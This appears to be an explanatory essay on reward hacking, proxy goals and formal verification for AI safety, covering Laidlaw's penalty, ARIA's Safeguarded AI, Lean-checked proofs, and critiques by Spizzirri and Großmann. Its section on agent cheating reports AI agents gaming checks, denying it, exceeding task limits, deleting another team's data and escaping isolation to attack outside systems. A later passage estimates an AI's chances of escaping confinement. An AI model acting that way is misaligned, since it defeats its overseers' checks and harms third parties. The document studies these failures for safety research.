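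In one simulation, an AI controls a few of the cars on a motorway. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When humans drive, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But an AI trained on average speed parks its cars across the slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway moves quickly while the cars trying to join wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that an AI can safely optimize such a proxy if it stays close enough to ordinary behaviour. If we measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations,

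$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the AI departs from the base policy. If it confines itself to a third of the usual situations and actions and visits them three times as often, $\chi^2 = 2$. If it confines itself to a fifth, $\chi^2 = 4$. With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1, the first AI improves the true score by at least 0.19 standard deviations. For the second, the formula gives $-0.25$, so it doesn't rule out harm.

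They tested a penalty based on this formula in several simulations. These are the true scores in the four realistic ones, and higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
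| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty prevented reward hacking every time. It achieved most of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks but little in the pandemic task. These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true score, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't measure. An AI that has to stay near ordinary behaviour will also miss good strategies that nobody has tried.

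For the chatbot, a large *reward model* (a program that predicts which replies people will prefer) stood in for the true goal, and a smaller one was the proxy. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had used this arrangement in an influential study of overoptimization, published in 2023. As Neth notes, they found that the true score rose at first and then fell as optimization continued, as in the simple models. But the larger reward model is only a better proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could exploit it too, so they did not train a chatbot on it.

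### Measurements of cheating by AI agents

Many AI systems now work as agents that write code and carry out long tasks on computers, often with an automatic check at the end. In this setting, reward hacking means passing the check while violating the task's intent.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Some searched the internet for published solutions or attacked systems outside the task. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 14.1 per cent, or 67 of 475. One task was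 impossible because of a configuration error, and the model kept trying until it set off a security alarm by running code that contacted outside internet services.

In December, the AI security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a large file that another team was still using. The other team's needs were an omitted feature, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's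 model, and keeping the file they needed conflicted with freeing space.

Small differences in this ranking mean little because the margins of error are wide. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 4.1 per cent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The 25 scenarios covered 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

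Rates also depend on the wording of the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that he was testing its "ability" to beat a strong chess program. Astra used a chess engine available on its computer in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. Astra played five games under this definition, never used the engine, and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, but the difference from 20 out of 20 is large. Hoang argues that Astra's behaviour in the first 20 games may not have been cheating, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count a tool as part of its ability.

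Whether an agent cheats also depends on what its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent cheated. So a cheating rate measured on a single agent may be a poor guide to how a team will behave.

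Cheating is also hard to detect, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, although an agent might find others.

Cheating also happens outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, and an AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified these reports or knows how many tasks went well, so they can't show how often reward hacking happens. In a more serious case in July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About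 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

These results do not test the theorems directly, because the studies count shortcuts and the theorems concern the limit of optimization. But they show that capable systems do exploit what a check omits. Some models take shortcuts at low rates, which is good evidence that developers can reduce the problem at present levels of optimization pressure, but much weaker evidence about higher levels.

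### Describing with a definition and aiming at it

An omission that is harmless when people use a definition to describe something or prove a limit can be disastrous when they use the same definition as a target. Optimizing for the definition can save resources by neglecting whatever it leaves out. A description such as Newton's law doesn't create this problem because it doesn't change what it describes.

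Shannon's channel capacity has been used both as a limit and as a target. As a limit on speed, it ignores delay, but this doesn't weaken the proof, because if no code can beat the limit, no quick code can either. An engineer whose only target is to get as close to capacity as possible with as few errors as possible, however, will generally need longer and longer blocks of text, and a telephone caller might wait an hour for a perfect reply. Promptness gets worse because the target omits it, as beauty does in Neth's example. Engineers avoid this by also limiting the delay.

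Shannon left out meaning too, yet messages keep their meaning even when engineers optimize hard for capacity. The code has to reproduce every message correctly, so engineers gain nothing by distorting the meaning. A feature can therefore be safely left out of a target if making it worse doesn't improve the measured features.

An incomplete proxy can also work if the best outcome has little of the omitted feature anyway. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is $x + 2y$, resources limit $x + y$ to 5, and the proxy is $y$. Each unit of $y$ uses as many resources as a unit of $x$ but is worth twice as much, so putting all the resources into $y$ maximizes both the proxy and true utility.

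Something outside the target may also keep the omitted feature at an acceptable level. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out that contracts between people are usually, perhaps necessarily, incomplete, and that people rely on an outside structure to interpret them. A builder working for a fixed price might save money on anything the contract omits, but building regulations and the wish for a good reputation limit this. In Neth's first example, a rule that beauty must be at least 3 would leave the optimizer at a true utility of 6.58. Someone would have to measure beauty to enforce the rule, but checking a minimum is often easier than putting a value on every amount.

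The robust definitions Wentworth hopes for would avoid the problem by leaving out nothing that matters. Without such a definition, people can still use an incomplete target if the optimization is weak, or if someone notices the damage and stops it, as teachers do when they see that pupils are learning only for the exam. Neither condition holds in cryptography, because attackers optimize hard and don't stop when someone notices the damage. With AI, optimization tends to get stronger as systems become more capable, so a target that did no harm for years can become harmful even if it hasn't changed.

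## Whether formalized alignment would capture only a proxy: the dispute from 2024 to 2026

If AI systems exploit whatever a target omits, testing them is a weak safeguard, because nobody can test every situation. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) pointed out that although ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, users got round its safety measures within a day of release. They wanted the developers of powerful systems to provide something closer to a proof, and cited bridge-building as a precedent. By their account, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

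### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A system of the kind they propose has three parts besides the AI:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

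Suppose an AI runs the pump that fills a town's water tank, which is 10 metres deep. The specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, the level rises by at most half a metre a minute while the pump is on and never rises while it is off. The AI reads the level once a minute and switches the pump off if the reading is 9 metres or more. The proof has two cases. After a reading below 9 metres, the level stays below 9.5 until the next reading. After a reading of 9 or more, the pump is off and the level can't rise. So if the level starts below 9 metres, it never reaches 9.5, and the tank never overflows.

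The proof would not help if rain got into the tank, because the world model does not include rain. The proof also assumes that the gauge works. An AI that never switched the pump on would satisfy the specification, but the town would have no water.

Dalrymple and colleagues are open about this, and they give a formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

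$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

With one step a minute, the guarantee for a year is only about 59 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, and 99.95 per cent if it is one in a billion. Nobody can prove the value of $\varepsilon$, which has to be estimated from experience with tanks, pumps and weather. $\varepsilon$ may also grow when a powerful AI searches for plans that are safe in the model, since some of those plans will look safe only because the model is wrong about them.

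The proposal has one defence against optimization pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues require that an AI be able to satisfy a specification completely, so it gains nothing by going further. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, an AI told only to keep happiness at 3 or more could stop at 3. The instruction doesn't protect beauty, but the AI no longer has a reason to sacrifice it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much they cover, from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties. Engineers already write such rules for aircraft and robots, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to state. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who gets it, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

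Some critics think the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan for taking control would itself need an accurate model, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough model is too. This argument seems weak, because the AI would only need to understand one way of taking control, while a model used to guarantee safety has to cover all of them. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect them.

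### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme built on these ideas, with £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, such as balancing a power grid. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

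The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was little point in paying teams to train specialized ones. The £18 million went to software tools for writing and checking proofs instead. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. One reason it gave was that AI progress had falsified its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

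The results so far are early. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theoretical projects as closed and others as active, and the agency is still taking applications for cybersecurity work. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann's list of systems that researchers might verify includes compilers, medical devices and transport signals, but no general-purpose chatbot.

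ARIA has narrowed the programme's question. The original aim was to find out how to make powerful AI safe, and the work is now mostly about how to build software and infrastructure that people can trust in a world with powerful AI. This change isn't evidence that the original idea was wrong. ARIA changed course because AI improved quickly and political agreement looked unlikely, and it didn't report that anyone had tried and failed to write a broad safety specification.

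### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

ARIA was right that general AI models would soon be good at proofs. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), from the AI company Axiom, announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote it in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

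Nobody has to read those lines to trust the proof, because Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every logical step. The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that one was a flaw in a published argument for an important theorem, and that they found a way around it.

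The kernel can't check whether the final statement is the one mathematicians intended. The list in the theorem includes sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type. If someone defined "group of Lie type" so loosely that every finite simple group qualified, the theorem would be trivial, and the kernel would accept a one-page proof. So people still have to read the definitions. This is manageable for the classification, because experts agree on what the list should contain.

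A smaller result a year earlier had shown the risk that a formal statement may not match the intended problem. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved in Lean a statement of problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that before anyone got excited, someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct.

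The problem is about adding up powers. Choose some whole numbers, say 3, 4 and 7, and list their powers:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The question is which numbers we can make by adding entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. The chosen numbers $d_1, d_2, \dots$ have to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\frac{1}{d_2-1}+\dots\ \ge 1,$$

and 3, 4 and 7 do, since $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac16 = 1$.

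In the version that Aristotle proved, the 1 at the start of each list is available, and then the answer is easy. Put all the entries in order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. A known result, Brown's criterion, states that we can make every whole number if each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it. To check this, let $N$ be any entry. In the list for $d$, the powers below $N$ add up to

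$$1+d+\dots+d^{m-1} = \frac{d^m-1}{d-1} \ge \frac{N-1}{d-1},$$

where $d^m$ is the first power that is at least $N$. Adding these up over all the lists gives at least $N-1$, because the fractions $1/(d-1)$ add up to at least 1. So $N$ is at most one more than the sum of the smaller entries, as required.

The harder version leaves out the 1s and requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor. This lowers each list's total by 1, so the argument no longer works. With 3, 4 and 7, we can't make 5, 8 or 22. The difficult question is whether such gaps always stop eventually.

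Erdős had stated the problem in three papers. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that Aristotle had solved this weaker version. It also quotes Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran Aristotle, who believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on the website, or slightly stronger. They can both be right, because the Lean statement matched the website and the website matched two of Erdős's papers, but those two papers did not state the interesting problem. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle looked for a proof and found the easy reading within hours.

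A few weeks later, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) described the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regard as fully solved by an AI on its own, so the earlier episode doesn't show that AI systems can solve only misstated problems. Sothanaphan translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics, which makes it easier to see exactly what the AI proved.

Specifications for AI agents have the same weakness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that formal translations of ordinary instructions usually have correct grammar but often have the wrong meaning. For example, someone might turn "make a new backup before you delete an old one" into "every deletion comes after some backup". A verifier would then approve a thousand deletions after a single backup. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into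 the specs". The programme therefore also funds tools that show people surprising cases, such as a log with one backup and a thousand deletions, so that they can say whether that is what they meant.

This helps when somebody knows what they meant. The third paper settled the question for Erdős's problem. But people who want an AI to respect human values may disagree about the surprising cases, or may never have thought about them.

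### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a paper first posted in December 2025, argues that three old philosophical problems together defeat any fixed definition of human values:

1. What people choose doesn't determine what they ought to choose. Someone who picks one chatbot reply over another may be acting on a principle or a whim, or may have misread the options, and the recorded click is the same.
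2. Some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common scale. If so, no single score can represent them all.
3. A capable AI changes the world that the definition was written for. An assistant may have to get a user's consent before it acts. If the user has come to trust it like a friend, partly because training rewarded whatever made users trusting, the user may agree to things they would otherwise have refused. The definition of consent as explicit approval doesn't cover this.

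Each problem has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri thinks the remedies undermine one another. For instance, developers can keep several scores instead of one, but somebody must decide between them when they conflict, and can't work out how from data about people's choices. Developers can also collect new data, but people will answer in the old terms.

Spizzirri accepts specifications in general, since every government and every mind depends on them, but objects to *closure*, when a specification stops changing in response to whatever it governs. On this view, retraining an AI every month replaces one fixed target with another. Spizzirri wants systems whose values, and the concepts behind them, keep developing through contact with people, somewhat as a child's do.

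The second problem seems to count equally against this alternative. An open system also has to act when liberty and equality conflict, and Spizzirri concedes that openness is only a way of living with the conflict. The third problem is more persuasive, but it mainly supports revising definitions often. Legislators can amend a law on consent when they discover a new kind of manipulation. A target that stays fixed between revisions is dangerous only if an AI can do serious damage before the next revision. A very capable autonomous system may be able to, but Spizzirri agrees that closed specifications are often good enough for limited tools that people monitor.

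Spizzirri also admits that "open specification" may be only a placeholder for a solution, and that values which develop freely could drift away from human ones. This could happen even if the AI started with a good definition, because it would be able to outgrow any definition it was given.

### Großmann's argument

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) goes further and objects to treating alignment as a property that researchers could verify once and for all. The first reason is that nobody has identified a unique, stable target. If we judge an AI by its eventual effects, the verdict can change long afterwards. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have seemed perfectly aligned, but if transformers later caused a disaster, we would have to call it misaligned in retrospect. Großmann therefore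 thinks researchers should fix the target in advance, but to do so they must choose among people's conflicting values.

Voting doesn't always resolve such conflicts. Suppose three people have to decide what an AI moderator should do with an offensive post:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | remove it | add a warning | leave it |
| Ben | add a warning | leave it | remove it |
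| Cat | leave it | remove it | add a warning |

Two of the three prefer removing the post to adding a warning, two prefer adding a warning to leaving it unchanged, and two prefer leaving it unchanged to removing it. No set of scores can express the majority's view, because removal would have to score higher than a warning, a warning higher than leaving the post unchanged, and leaving it unchanged higher than removal. Großmann cites work that uses results of this kind to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

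Großmann's second reason is that nobody can verify alignment in general, even for a target that everyone accepts. No procedure can always decide whether a sufficiently expressive system has a given property, a limit closely related to Turing's result about halting. Rare failures also add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses fails a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

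The third reason is that aligned systems can do harm together or through their effects on society. Großmann's example is software that directs police patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records happen to show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. If the police patrol wherever the count is higher and record only the crimes they find there, the first count keeps growing and the second stays at 10, even though every record is accurate. A specification for a single decision would omit this effect.

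Großmann is probably right that alignment has no unique definition, but some definitions can still be useful. Carnap never expected a vague concept to have a single correct replacement, and cryptographers use several definitions of security for different purposes. The result about verification rules out only a method that works for every system. Engineers can still build a particular system together with its proof, as with the water tank, and Wentworth made a similar argument about devices that leak secrets. Großmann accepts that narrow targets are achievable under restricted conditions. Großmann's argument is strongest against plans to solve alignment once, verify the solution and treat the problem as finished.

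### Pointing to human judgment

A definition can refer to what people value without listing it. "The legal speed limit on this road" is exact, although the limit differs between roads and a council can change it. Similarly, an AI's objective could refer to whatever people want or would approve of, as the robot's objective does in the off-switch game. Dalrymple and colleagues include such games among the ways to write a specification, and suggest that a definition of harm could refer to how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. Großmann discusses a related proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who want to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process, since people will never agree on one set of values.

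This is a good answer to the complaint that values are too varied and changeable to write down. Großmann replies that it only moves the difficulty, because someone now has to define a fair process. Spizzirri makes a similar point about moral procedures, and adds that assistance games assume a person's values take the form of a numerical score, an assumption rejected in the second problem.

Finding out what the definition refers to is also hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data can't identify a person's preferences uniquely, even in unlimited amounts. Suppose Dana always picks tea over coffee and coffee over water. Tea, coffee and water might be worth 10, 9 and 0 to her, or 10, 1 and 0. An AI must choose between bringing her coffee and trying a machine that produces tea half the time and water otherwise. The machine is worth 5 on average, so coffee is the better choice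 under the first set of values and the worse one under the second. Watching Dana choose among the three drinks, however many times, wouldn't show which set is right. Asking her about gambles would, but only if her answers are reliable.

A more serious difficulty is that an AI can change what the definition points to, which Großmann calls *performative target shift*. Suppose an AI runs a news service and its target is to give readers what they want at the end of the year. It could satisfy 70 per cent of readers by learning their present tastes, or 95 per cent by gradually training them to enjoy outrage, which is cheap to supply. The second plan meets the target better. If developers instead use what readers wanted in January, the AI has no reason to manipulate them, but it must also ignore readers who changed their minds for good reasons. The target could instead be what readers would want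 if nobody had manipulated them, but that requires a definition of manipulation.

So pointing replaces a very long list of values with a few questions about whose judgment counts, when, and under what influences. This is progress because people can debate those questions openly, and courts and parliaments have long experience with them. But even an exact answer to any of them could leave something out.

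### Narrow properties and partial guarantees

Other researchers want exact definitions only of smaller properties, not of alignment itself. Examples from Dalrymple and colleagues include a computer that provably can't be entered without the correct credentials and chips that stop working after a set time. Fonseca, who applies such methods to AI agents, describes recent work in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*. In one case, Aristotle fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version always gives the same results as the original.

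A definition is a proxy only in relation to some purpose. Someone who replaces a program with a faster one wants the same results, so the property "both programs give the same results" leaves out nothing important to that purpose. Similarly, a login screen is meant to ensure that nobody gets in without the correct password. That property becomes a proxy when someone uses it to call the computer "secure", because a thief with a stolen password also has the correct one. Strawson's complaint about changing the subject therefore applies only to the claim that the computer is secure.

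Ammann cites a case in which partial guarantees withstood attack. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, verified software held up against professional attackers on real machines, including a helicopter. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that verification can't remove every risk but can secure a large share of the vulnerable parts, and that AI may make it cheap enough to use widely.

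How much such proofs help depends on which escape routes they leave. Suppose an AI has ten possible ways out of its isolated computer, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. If proofs rule out seven of them, the chance falls to $1-0.9^3$, or about 27 per cent. But if one of the other three is certainly open and the AI will find it, the seven proofs do not lower the chance of escape.

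The proofs also have to apply to the real system, so *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the actual system among the things to check when a developer offers a proof as evidence of safety. Safe steps also don't always produce a safe result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions didn't reliably lead it to complete its tasks safely. This could happen in a bank transfer if a monitor let an agent take money out of one account and then stopped it from paying the money into another. The survey found no method that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and still useful.

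Großmann and Spizzirri don't dispute that narrow guarantees work, but they disagree with the defenders about whether enough of them would make a system that acts freely in the world safe. Nobody has shown that they would, but a proof that rules out one way to fail is worth having even if they wouldn't.

### Judgment where instructions run out

AI companies have mostly relied on ordinary language. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means that models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions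 as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment where instructions don't cover a case.

This avoids some of the trouble with exact definitions. A reader with good judgment would know that "make a new backup before you delete an old one" doesn't permit a thousand deletions after one backup. The document also doesn't need a common scale for its values.

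The drawback is that nobody can prove anything about it. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, it comes closest to level 2, a specification in ordinary language that an AI interprets in ways people can't inspect. Spizzirri objects to written principles of this kind because telling a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when the two conflict. Training then produces some balance between them that is hidden inside the model. The same could happen with human agency and harm minimization, which can conflict when a user wants to do something risky.

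Ordinary language doesn't get rid of proxies either, because a company still has to train the model on examples and scores derived from the document. As Großmann points out, a model trained on a finite number of examples may learn something other than what its developers intended. OpenAI says it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter, which might help them with unfamiliar cases. But testing whether a model has understood the reasons requires more examples and scores.

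### What would count as evidence against each view

Spizzirri states that the theory is wrong if a closed system stays aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous and meets new situations, and predicts that nobody will produce such a system. This test is fair in principle, but somebody has to judge whether the system stayed aligned. If the judges use a fixed standard, Spizzirri can object that the standard is closed too, so both sides would need to agree on the judges beforehand.

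Großmann's position would be hard to defend if researchers specified a broad target in advance, proved that a system would meet it in open-ended use, and then found that large numbers of such systems collectively did no serious harm. A verified water tank or login screen wouldn't count against it, because Großmann already accepts narrow successes.

Defenders of guaranteed safety would have to reconsider if verified systems kept failing because of gaps in their specifications or world models that careful reviewers had missed. ARIA is seeking this kind of evidence through its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, which includes a track for testing systems by attacking them. It has already abandoned one founding hypothesis, though it concerned how companies release AI. Ammann also lists the assumption, which could fail, that the most capable models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.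 The programme's success depends partly on this because it relies on AI agents to do much of the work.

The most damaging evidence against an approach based on judgment would be a model that can explain its principles correctly but still violates them when it believes nobody is watching, a problem that better wording in the document wouldn't fix.
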